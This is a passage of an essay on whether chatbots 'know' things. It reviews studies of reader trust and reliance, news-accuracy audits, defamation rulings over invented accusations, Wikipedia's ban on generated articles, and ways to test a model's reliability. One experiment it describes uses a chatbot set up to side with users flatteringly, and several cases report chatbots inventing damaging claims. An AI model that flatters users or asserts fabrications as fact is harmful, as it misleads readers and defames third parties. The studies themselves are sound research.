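| Model and type of question | Right answers | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
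| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only slightly better than chance. The task made them evaluate every answer, so this result does not show that they skipped evaluation. Most of them had no special knowledge of the subjects and had to rely mostly on how the explanation sounded, which helped them very little.

They also overestimated how often the models answered the multiple-choice questions correctly. This result is weaker evidence about everyday use, because the researchers had chosen questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, and the models got about half of them wrong. A reader who expects a chatbot to be right most of the time would look overconfident on such questions, even if that expectation is reasonable elsewhere.

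Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves in both of the study's experiments, and 82% of their answers matched the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

In the second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations. The data were about 25 times as probable if length affected confidence as if it did not. But the extra words did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only an answer and a statement of the model's confidence.

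The effect of length is good evidence for the empirical part of the Epistemia claim, because longer text made answers more convincing but no easier to judge. But the models are now old, and the study does not show how much people would rely on length if they could look things up.

### Whether people say that chatbots know things

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to rate how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. The ten states related to intelligence, including knowing, remembering and reasoning, received an average rating of 59. The ten related to experience, such as fear and pleasure, averaged 12. The participants therefore thought ChatGPT could know things to some extent, and they distinguished this from having feelings.

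In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) found the same division among 470 Americans without special knowledge of AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the models' cognitive abilities 4.6 on average and their emotional ones 1.75. Some participants had first watched a video of about five minutes presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video raised the cognitive ratings to 5.0, compared with about 4.5 in the other groups. In a follow-up nine months later, in August 2025, 604 new participants rated five cognitive abilities, including "knowing things", at 5.2 on average, down from 5.6 in the earlier group.

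These ratings do not show what people mean by "know". A person who says that a chatbot knows where Koraku-en is may mean only that it gives the right city. In *Justified True Belief revisited*, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues studied how people apply the word to a human being. They gave 1,295 Americans short descriptions of a man called Steve and asked whether he knew, for example, that an astrophysical phenomenon called Galactic Pulse exists. The descriptions differed in whether Steve was confident, whether the claim was true and how well it was supported.

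Steve's confidence had the largest effect on whether participants said that he knew a claim. When he was uncertain, they were about 42 percentage points less likely to say so. Whether the claim was true made a difference of about 18 points, and the quality of his justification at most about 5. More than half of the participants said that Steve knew a false claim when he was confident about it, but only about a quarter said that he knew a true and well-supported claim when he was uncertain.

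Participants' reluctance to say that Steve knew something when he was uncertain fits the belief condition on knowledge, but their willingness to say that he knew falsehoods conflicts with the truth condition. Some may have been describing the situation as Steve saw it. The result still raises a worry about chatbots, which can write confidently about anything. If people judge machines as they judged Steve, many will say that a chatbot knows about a court case it invented. This is a prediction, because Fischer and colleagues did not ask about machines.

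### Trust and reliance

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude towards an AI system, from reliance, a person's acceptance or rejection of its outputs. Researchers who measure only trust can miss what people do. Less reliance is not always better, because someone who rejects every answer also rejects the true ones. Readers need help rejecting more false answers without rejecting as many true ones.

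Colombatto and colleagues measured both trust and reliance. Their participants said which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice, and could then change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier human participants and was right 62% of the time. When it conflicted with their own answer, people switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT's intelligence higher switched more often. People who thought it more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to take its advice, and possibly slightly less likely (a correlation of −0.10).

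The switching changed participants' accuracy only slightly, from 62.7% to 63.1%. Each question had two options, so about half the switches must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

### Warnings and descriptions

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on 2,610 people. Each person discussed a real conflict in their life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the user's side. Participants saw either no label, a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI, a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with a sentence about the harm this can do to relationships.

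The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The first warning lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and in its moral qualities by 0.18. Neither warning clearly changed how strongly people believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see the chatbot but not how much it influences them.

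The contrast may be less sharp than that, because the two effects were almost the same size. The longer warning lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 and people's sense of being in the right by 0.09, though only the first drop was statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that the warnings had small effects on trust and, at most, small effects on influence.

The experiment was also about flattery, and Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether notices such as "may make mistakes" work better for factual errors. There is good reason to doubt that they do, because the same notice appears with true and false answers. It might lower trust in both, but it doesn't help the reader tell them apart.

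People's reports are poor evidence of whether a warning has worked. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate from 1 to 5 how much a disclaimer had influenced their opinion of a short text. The average was 3.12 when the text had no disclaimer and between 3.23 and 3.40 when it had one.

Chen and colleagues tested whether their videos changed how much people relied on a chatbot, as well as their opinions. In the follow-up, participants answered eight difficult questions with the help of a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers made half of Theta's answers wrong and gave half of the answers self-contradictory explanations. In one version, Theta correctly said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that diving there was completely banned.

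| Theta's answer | How often participants agreed with it |
|---|---|
| Correct | 71% |
| Incorrect | 80% |
| Consistent | 85% |
| Self-contradictory | 62% |

Participants agreed with the wrong answers at least as often as with the right ones, possibly because they already held some of the mistaken beliefs, but they did respond to contradictions. The videos made no clear difference to reliance overall, though people who had watched the machine video agreed with only 57% of the self-contradictory answers. In the first study, people who watched the tool video had reported more trust in models' outputs than those who watched the companion video.

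Chen and colleagues suggest that the machine video helped people stay vigilant. It may have, but half of the self-contradictory answers were correct, so the extra caution probably also led people to reject some correct answers. A contradiction shows that part of an explanation is wrong, but the answer can still be right, as it was about Port Royal.

### Expressions of uncertainty

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the model sounded in their second experiment. Explanations began with words such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose clearly at each step. But the researchers assigned these phrases without regard to whether the model was right, so expressions of doubt made readers trust correct answers less, as well as wrong ones. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that stick together after a collision have the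 same velocity, but one version of its explanation included the words "not completely sure".

To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence p, the researchers kept only the ratings for which:

- the model said "not sure" and p ≤ θ₁;
- the model said "somewhat sure" and θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂;
- the model said "sure" and p > θ₂.

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are cut-off points. In the remaining ratings, readers' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had seen the ordinary explanations.

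Matching the wording to the model's confidence looks more promising than a general warning because it gives readers different information about different answers. But the matching was simulated, and no group of readers saw matched wording throughout. It also works only if the model is well calibrated. The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, presumably because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one.

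### Sources and practice in checking

Some answers include links to sources, which a reader can open. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some citations were relevant and others were random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random.

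Trust was lower when people checked the citations, perhaps because they found that the sources did not support the answer. People who already had doubts may also have been more likely to check. Either way, citations can make an answer more persuasive to readers who never open them.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which a chatbot's sources made people more confident in their own answers to factual questions. People who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the chatbot, though they still sometimes relied on it too much. Other studies have found that people often don't open the links.

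Teaching people about chatbots can backfire. In a 2025 experiment, Puppart and Aru gave high-school students a text about how ChatGPT works and what its limits are, then asked them to solve maths puzzles with its recommendations, half of which were wrong. The text did not significantly reduce how often students followed the wrong recommendations, but it led them to ignore more of the correct ones.

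In the eyewitness experiment that Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite, people learned from experience to discount misleading confidence. The participants in Colombatto's quiz could not learn this way because they saw the advice but not the correct answers. More than a third of the advice was wrong, yet they took it about as often in the second half of the quiz as in the first. People probably need to find out which answers were wrong to learn from practice, and chatbot users often never do.

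### Answers about the news

How much harm misplaced trust does depends partly on how often everyday answers are wrong. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC examined this for news in a large audit. According to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 media organisations in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Professional journalists took part in the work. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* gives the main results:

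| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| Serious problems with sourcing | 31% |
| Major problems with accuracy | 20% |

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from DW, one of the participating broadcasters, says that assistants misrepresent the news in 45% of cases. That figure includes answers whose main fault was a missing or incorrect attribution, so readers could easily mistake it for the share of answers that are false. The 20% with major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, is closer to what most people mean by a wrong answer, and is still a high rate for anyone who accepts answers without checking.

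Gemini's answers had significant issues in 76% of cases, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, which EBU (2025) attributes largely to poor sourcing. The EBU and BBC report describes some improvement since an earlier BBC study, though the results are not directly comparable. The percentages describe the assistants of 2025, and developers have since released newer models. News is also harder than many other subjects because it changes so quickly.

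In a companion guide, the EBU and BBC list among the assistants' faults an over-confident tone, invented sources, and sources that are hard to check. Each of these makes it harder for readers to notice other errors.

According to Reuters Institute figures that AIB quotes, 7% of people who read news online used AI assistants to get it in 2025, as did 15% of those under 25. Use for other purposes was much more common, with at least half of Colombatto's sample of American adults using a chatbot about once a week or more in the summer of 2024. Neither figure shows how many of these people check the answers. A person who asks a chatbot about the news usually doesn't know the story yet, so she is unlikely to notice an invented detail unless she opens another source.

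## How to describe language models to the public

People who ask a chatbot about the news or a garden usually want an answer they can use without opening another source. Companies offer chatbots for this purpose but warn that the answers may be wrong. For example, OpenAI's terms of use warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information", according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*.

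Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes at the top of search results. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) quotes a Google statement that "the overwhelming majority of responses provide accurate information". But Google's lawyers argued in a Munich court that users know they must not trust AI-generated information blindly and have to check it. These claims are compatible, since a source can be right most of the time and still need checking. But people will probably check the answers less if they hear only that the answers are accurate than if they hear only that they need checking.

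When a radio host sued OpenAI for defamation, the company suggested that ChatGPT's outputs can never count as statements of fact because they are "probabilistic", according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. This confuses how a sentence was produced with what it means. "Koraku-en is in Okayama" is a claim about a garden even if a random process produced it, and people read it as one.

### One answer, four descriptions

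Philosophers still disagree about whether language models know anything, so writers have to choose how to describe them. A writer can deny that models know things, use "knows" as everyday shorthand, coin a new term for what models have, or avoid a general verdict and say where each claim came from and how someone checked it. The table below describes the same answer about Koraku-en in each of these ways. The last column is an untested guess about readers.

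| Policy | Sentence | What a reader would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Deny knowledge | "The chatbot put Koraku-en in Okayama, but it doesn't know where the garden is." | The answer was a guess, and the garden could be anywhere. |
| Use shorthand | "The chatbot knows that Koraku-en is in Okayama." | The garden is in Okayama, and the chatbot can be trusted about other gardens too. |
| Coin a term | "The chatbot has knowledgeS that Koraku-en is in Okayama." | The chatbot has some technical property, which may or may not mean that the answer is right. |
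| Give origin and check | "Without opening a source, the chatbot answered that Koraku-en is in Okayama, and a city map shows the garden there." | The garden is in Okayama, because the map shows it. |

### Denying that models know anything

The best argument for denying that language models have knowledge is that people are too quick to see a mind behind fluent text. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. They argue that ordinary grammar encourages it. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb makes ChatGPT a speaker. Even experts write this way, which assumes the understanding that is in dispute. Freire and colleagues don't claim that grammar alone causes the mistake, and it probably doesn't, since people say that a sign "says" no parking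 without thinking it has a mind. The comparison is limited, though, because ChatGPT can answer follow-up questions and a sign can't.

Denying that language models have knowledge can lead the public to underestimate them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) collects slogans such as "just autocomplete", "stochastic parrots" and "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web". Several began as limited arguments. The JPEG slogan, for example, compared the models to compressed images, which lose detail. Lin thinks such slogans become misleading when people detach them from the original argument and treat them as complete descriptions of the systems.

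Lin also finds this mistake in publishers' rules for authors. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science have both stated that language models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin makes the fair objection that this treats creative and critical thinking as all or nothing. Lin would instead ask which tasks are at issue and how reliably a particular system does them.

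Lin's objection to another APS sentence, which warns that models "can generate content that is linguistically but not scientifically plausible", is less convincing. Lin thinks the sentence encourages readers to see models as mere text generators. But the warning is true, and an author who has just received a list of invented references needs it.

Saying that language models know nothing has the same weakness as putting a blanket notice on everything they write. The claim applies equally to an invented court case and a computer-checked proof, so it doesn't help readers decide which answers to use. It also takes a side in an unsettled dispute, so a writer who makes it should have an argument for it.

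### "Knows" as shorthand

People already talk about machines as if they had minds, and it rarely does any harm. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan defended the habit in *Talking About Large Language Models*, first released in 2022. If someone complains that her watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, nobody thinks watches realise things. "The chatbot knows where Koraku-en is" is just as short and easy to understand.

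Shanahan warns that this shorthand becomes risky when the machine can hold a conversation, because listeners may start to take it literally and miss what the system is doing. Knowing that "Burundi" is a likely continuation of "The country to the south of Rwanda is", he points out, differs from knowing that Burundi is to the south of Rwanda. He also distinguishes the bare model from the larger system around it, which may be able to search the web. A reader who is told that "the chatbot knows" can't tell whether the answer came from the model alone or from the larger system. Shanahan advises us to keep reminding ourselves how these systems work.

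The Burundi example shows that knowing which word is likely to come next is different from knowing the fact itself. It doesn't show that models have only the first kind of knowledge, and evidence about their internal states and later training bears on whether they do. The caution about saying that a model "knows" something applies either way. Even Cappelen and Dever, who think ChatGPT literally knows things, could agree that the word leaves open whether it looked something up.

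A more practical problem is that "knows" leads readers to generalise. If a guide knows where Koraku-en is, a tourist can reasonably expect her to know other famous gardens, and to say so when she doesn't know one. These expectations come from experience with people, and a model may meet neither. "Knows that" also commits the writer to the claim being true. A journalist who writes that a chatbot knows the garden is in Okayama is also asserting that it is there, perhaps without having checked.

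Lin also criticises descriptions that err in this direction, such as "superhuman reasoners" and "protominds", and recommends describing what systems can do without treating fluency as evidence of beliefs or desires. Freire and colleagues add that better performance might only strengthen the illusion of a mind. It might, but the same could be said of any behavioural evidence, so the possibility is a reason to be careful but isn't evidence that models lack minds.

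Word choice may also matter less than either side thinks, since the videos in Chen and colleagues' study made no clear overall difference to how much viewers relied on a chatbot.

### A separate word

Researchers who dislike both options have proposed new terms. Krzanowski and Lipińska propose "KnowledgeS", and Yildirim and Paul propose "instrumental knowledge". Freire and colleagues suggest "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits. New terms are useful because their inventors can define them exactly and say what evidence would show that the term applies to a system. Two researchers who disagree about the mind could then agree on whether a model has instrumental knowledge of chess.

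Outside research, this advantage mostly disappears. Few newspaper readers will look up a definition, and "knowledgeS" sounds like "knowledges" when read aloud. The term also seems too broad. If it means the structured text that models produce, it includes both an invented court case and the location of Koraku-en, and readers lose the one thing "knows" reliably conveys, that the claim is true.

A technical term made from familiar words can mislead. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) define an "epistemic AI agent" as an entity that pursues goals related to knowledge without continuous human input and actively shapes the information around it. They state that such an agent need not have justified beliefs, but someone who reads the term in a headline will probably assume it has them.

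### Where the claim came from

The remaining policy is to report where a claim came from and how it was checked, without deciding whether the model knows it. For example, a reporter can write that ChatGPT named a court case that no legal database lists, or that Claude wrote a proof that several proof checkers accepted. Both sentences avoid the word "knows" and still give readers what they need to decide what to do with the answer.

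SAGE, one of the publishers whose rules Lin revises, warned authors that some models were trained only on text up to a certain year and so might have incomplete knowledge of a topic. Lin would ask whether the particular system uses only what it learned in training or also searches current sources, and how anyone verifies its key claims in either case. These questions are better than a warning about training dates, because a training date doesn't show whether a model can search for newer information or whether it is right about the distant past. Freire and colleagues similarly recommend describing particular capacities and the evidence for them.

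The main drawback of this policy is that someone has to do the checking. The resulting description is also too long for most headlines. Writers may be unable to give the origin of a claim in any detail. When a model states that Koraku-en is in Okayama without opening a source, a writer can report that it did so, but usually can't say which guidebooks it learned this from. The policy also doesn't give teachers a simple answer when a pupil asks whether the chatbot knows things. The honest answer is that it depends on what knowing requires, which most pupils will find unsatisfying.

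The four policies suit different occasions. Friends deciding which train to catch can say that the chatbot knows the timetable, as long as they also check the departure board. In published work, readers can't ask what the writer meant, so it is worth saying where an answer came from and whether anyone checked it. Researchers can use a special term if they define it. Flatly denying that language models know anything is the hardest policy to justify, because it sounds like a research finding and doesn't help readers tell true answers from false ones.

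### Wikipedia's answer

Wikipedia's editors had to decide how to handle generated text before philosophers had settled whether language models have knowledge. In August 2025 editors of the English edition agreed that administrators could quickly delete pages that a language model had written and no person had properly reviewed. Signs of such pages include references to works that don't exist and leftover remarks addressed to the chatbot's user. In March 2026 the editors prohibited the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, except that editors may use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing and to help translate articles from other languages, if they check the result.

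Editors gave as their reason for the ban that generated text often breaks Wikipedia's main content policies. One of these, verifiability, requires that readers be able to check an article's claims against reliable published sources. This policy has never depended on what the writer knows. Even the world's leading expert on pines can't add an unpublished observation to the article on pines. So editors could support the ban even if they thought models knew a great deal.

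The ban is broader than verifiability requires, since it excludes even accurate generated text with good sources. Its supporters can reply that a model produces a page in seconds, while a volunteer may need an hour to check it. Editors also can't enforce the ban by judging style alone, because some people write like chatbots.

### The embezzlement that never happened

Courts have had to decide what a reader may reasonably take from a chatbot's answer. The best-known American case, described in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), began when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then gave it only a link. ChatGPT replied that it could not open documents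 online, but after he tried several times it produced a summary in which the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from the foundation. Walters had nothing to do with the suit, and nobody had accused him of this.

Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company on three separate grounds:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating "actual facts".
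2. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or, since he was a public figure, that it met the stricter standard of knowing about the falsehood or being aware that it was likely.
3. Walters admitted that the output had done him no damage.

The court's finding about facts concerned a reader, Riehl, who had a lot of specific information, so it doesn't establish that nobody can reasonably take ChatGPT's answers as fact. ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it couldn't read the link and that the lawsuit was later than its training data. Riehl had the real complaint, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT produced what the court called "flat-out fictional responses". He worked out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The court also counted OpenAI's general disclaimers, but it didn't have to decide whether they were enough by themselves.

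*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the case was too weak to offer many lessons, but that if disclaimers alone can defeat such claims, there will be nothing left to litigate. AEI, an American think tank, published a commentary defending the ruling as good policy on the grounds that it gives developers a reason to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists a reason to check what chatbots tell them. The ruling clearly gives developers an incentive to warn users, but their incentive to reduce errors depends on how much credit courts give for warnings, because a notice costs far less than a more accurate model.

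### Munich, Berlin and Delaware

A year later LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, reached a very different result in the AI Overviews case. Google's own software suggested searching for a publisher's name with the German word for a scam. The overview for that search began with "Yes" and said that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. The model had mixed up the publisher with other companies. None of the linked pages made the connection, and the page cited as the main source, a law firm's warning, didn't mention the publisher.

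The court treated the overview as Google's own statement and issued a temporary injunction against most of the claims. Google argued that users could check the links. The court agreed that they could, but held that this doesn't normally free anyone from liability for a false statement. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The judges added that the overview contained no sign that it might be unreliable, and that it would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

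According to Techdirt, the court also said that an AI's opinion is "the result of an algorithm" and not a conviction anyone has acquired. So the judges held Google responsible for the overview even though they denied that it expressed a belief. Who must answer for a text is a separate question from whether the model believes it. Google said it would appeal.

Days later LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a claim against Google over AI-generated search answers that named cheap imitations of well-known perfumes. It held that Google only provided the technical means of presenting other websites' content. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* describes this as the opposite of the Munich ruling. The two courts described the technology differently, but they were also answering different questions. The Berlin case was about trademarks, and Google could only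 have infringed them by using the brand names in its own commercial communication. The Berlin answers also summarised comparisons that were on other websites, while the Munich overview made an accusation that was on none of them. A court could consistently treat a faithful summary as other people's content and an invented connection as Google's own.

In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a defamation suit against Google. He alleges that its AI products falsely accused him of crimes including sexual assault. Google cited the Georgia ruling in *Walters*, but Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, found that it didn't apply, because the Georgia court ruled after both sides had gathered evidence and she had no such evidence yet. She also noted that Delaware law doesn't require a reader to have believed the statement. She declined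 to rule on Google's disclaimers without knowing which users had seen them and how prominent they were. Her decision doesn't find Google liable.

Part of the complaint shows how tempting it is to treat a chatbot as a witness. Starbuck says that Google's AI admitted to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he can't accuse the system of constantly making things up and then rely on its output. Adams let the figure stand because at this stage she only had to ask whether it was possible. Unless the chatbot had access to records of other people's conversations, the figure is very weak evidence, because a chatbot can invent a precise number as easily as a court case.

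### What a general notice can do

A general notice does some good because it is true and gives users fair warning not to rely on an answer alone when a mistake would be serious. No developer can check billions of answers in advance, and the Georgia court worried that liability for every error would make it impossible to operate a language model.

But a notice doesn't relieve a company of all responsibility for a product people rely on. Suppose a pharmacy labeled every bottle with a warning that some bottles contain the wrong tablets. The label would be accurate, but it wouldn't excuse the pharmacy, because patients couldn't tell which bottles to avoid. We can expect more of a pharmacist than of a developer, because a pharmacist can inspect every bottle. Still, developers can do more than attach the same notice to every answer. For example, they can train a model to decline to answer when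 it is likely to be wrong, or have software compare a summary with its sources. The Munich court thought Google could have made that comparison, at least once the publishers had complained.

A notice also can't directly protect people who aren't using the product. Walters never asked ChatGPT anything, so a warning to Riehl could protect him only if Riehl took it seriously and didn't repeat the accusation. A general notice doesn't cover errors the company already knows about, either. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the first of the 22 statements in his complaint. If his letters described the same falsehoods, "may make mistakes" no longer adequately described what the company knew.

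The legal value of notices may also decline. Tedone (2026) points out in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the more people trust AI, the harder it will be to argue that a reasonable user doesn't take its answers as fact. Companies are working to increase that trust, and a company that advertises accurate answers can't consistently claim that no sensible person would believe them.

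### Before calling a model a source of knowledge

A source of knowledge, such as a railway timetable, doesn't have to know anything itself. Calling a language model a source of knowledge in some field means that people can learn from its answers in that field. That claim needs evidence about the answers and about how people can check them.

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, propose that trustworthy AI agents need demonstrable competence, falsifiability (people must be able to show when the agent is wrong) and "epistemically virtuous behaviors". They add technical systems for tracing where information came from. They set aside whether models have justified beliefs, because they think a system's effects on people matter more for safety. Their employer sells such systems and so has an interest in the standard, but the proposal asks more of developers than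 a general notice does. Combined with Lin's questions and with the demand of Karnatak and colleagues that users can see which evidence supports which claim, it suggests five things to show:

1. Which system is meant, including its version and whether it can search, and which kinds of question the claim covers.
2. How many of the answers it gives to such questions are right, when people ask them in their own words.
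3. What it does when it lacks the information, or when the question contains a false assumption.
4. Whether users can trace important claims to sources that support them.
5. Who corrects mistakes, and how soon.

The accuracy a model needs depends on its use. One wrong answer in fifty may be acceptable for a pub quiz but not for questions about doses of medicine.

A developer is in the best position to provide evidence for claims about its model's knowledge and should meet the highest standard. It can test the model on thousands of questions in each field. It should publish how many answers were wrong and how many questions the model declined to answer, since a single score can combine the two. It should also let outsiders run their own tests. A developer that says "Our model is an expert in law" should publish results for law, preferably for the countries and areas of law that customers will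 ask about.

A journalist usually can't run such tests, so she needs results from someone independent of the developer before calling a model a reliable source on a subject such as tax. She doesn't need to judge the model to use a single claim in an article. If the chatbot led her to a government document, she can read and cite the document. A claim that she can't confirm anywhere else is a lead, and she can't publish it yet.

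A teacher can run a small test, but should be careful about what it shows. Suppose she draws 60 questions at random from the kind her pupils ask about Japanese history, and the model answers all of them correctly. If its true error rate is p, and the questions are independent, the chance of this perfect result is

(1 − p)⁶⁰

If the error rate p were 5%, the chance that every answer in her test would be correct is still about one in twenty. So the test gives her good reason to think that the error rate is below about 5%, but not that it is zero. Getting n correct answers out of n supports an upper limit of roughly 3/n, so she would need about 300 correct answers in a row to bring the limit down to 1%. If 30 pupils each ask ten questions, a 5% error rate would mean about 15 wrong answers, and the pupils won't know which ones are wrong.

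She could reasonably tell the class that this chatbot is a good place to start on Japanese history and that they should confirm anything they put in an essay. Her test doesn't cover chemistry, or questions much harder than the ones she tried. If the company replaces the model during the school year, she will have to test the new one.
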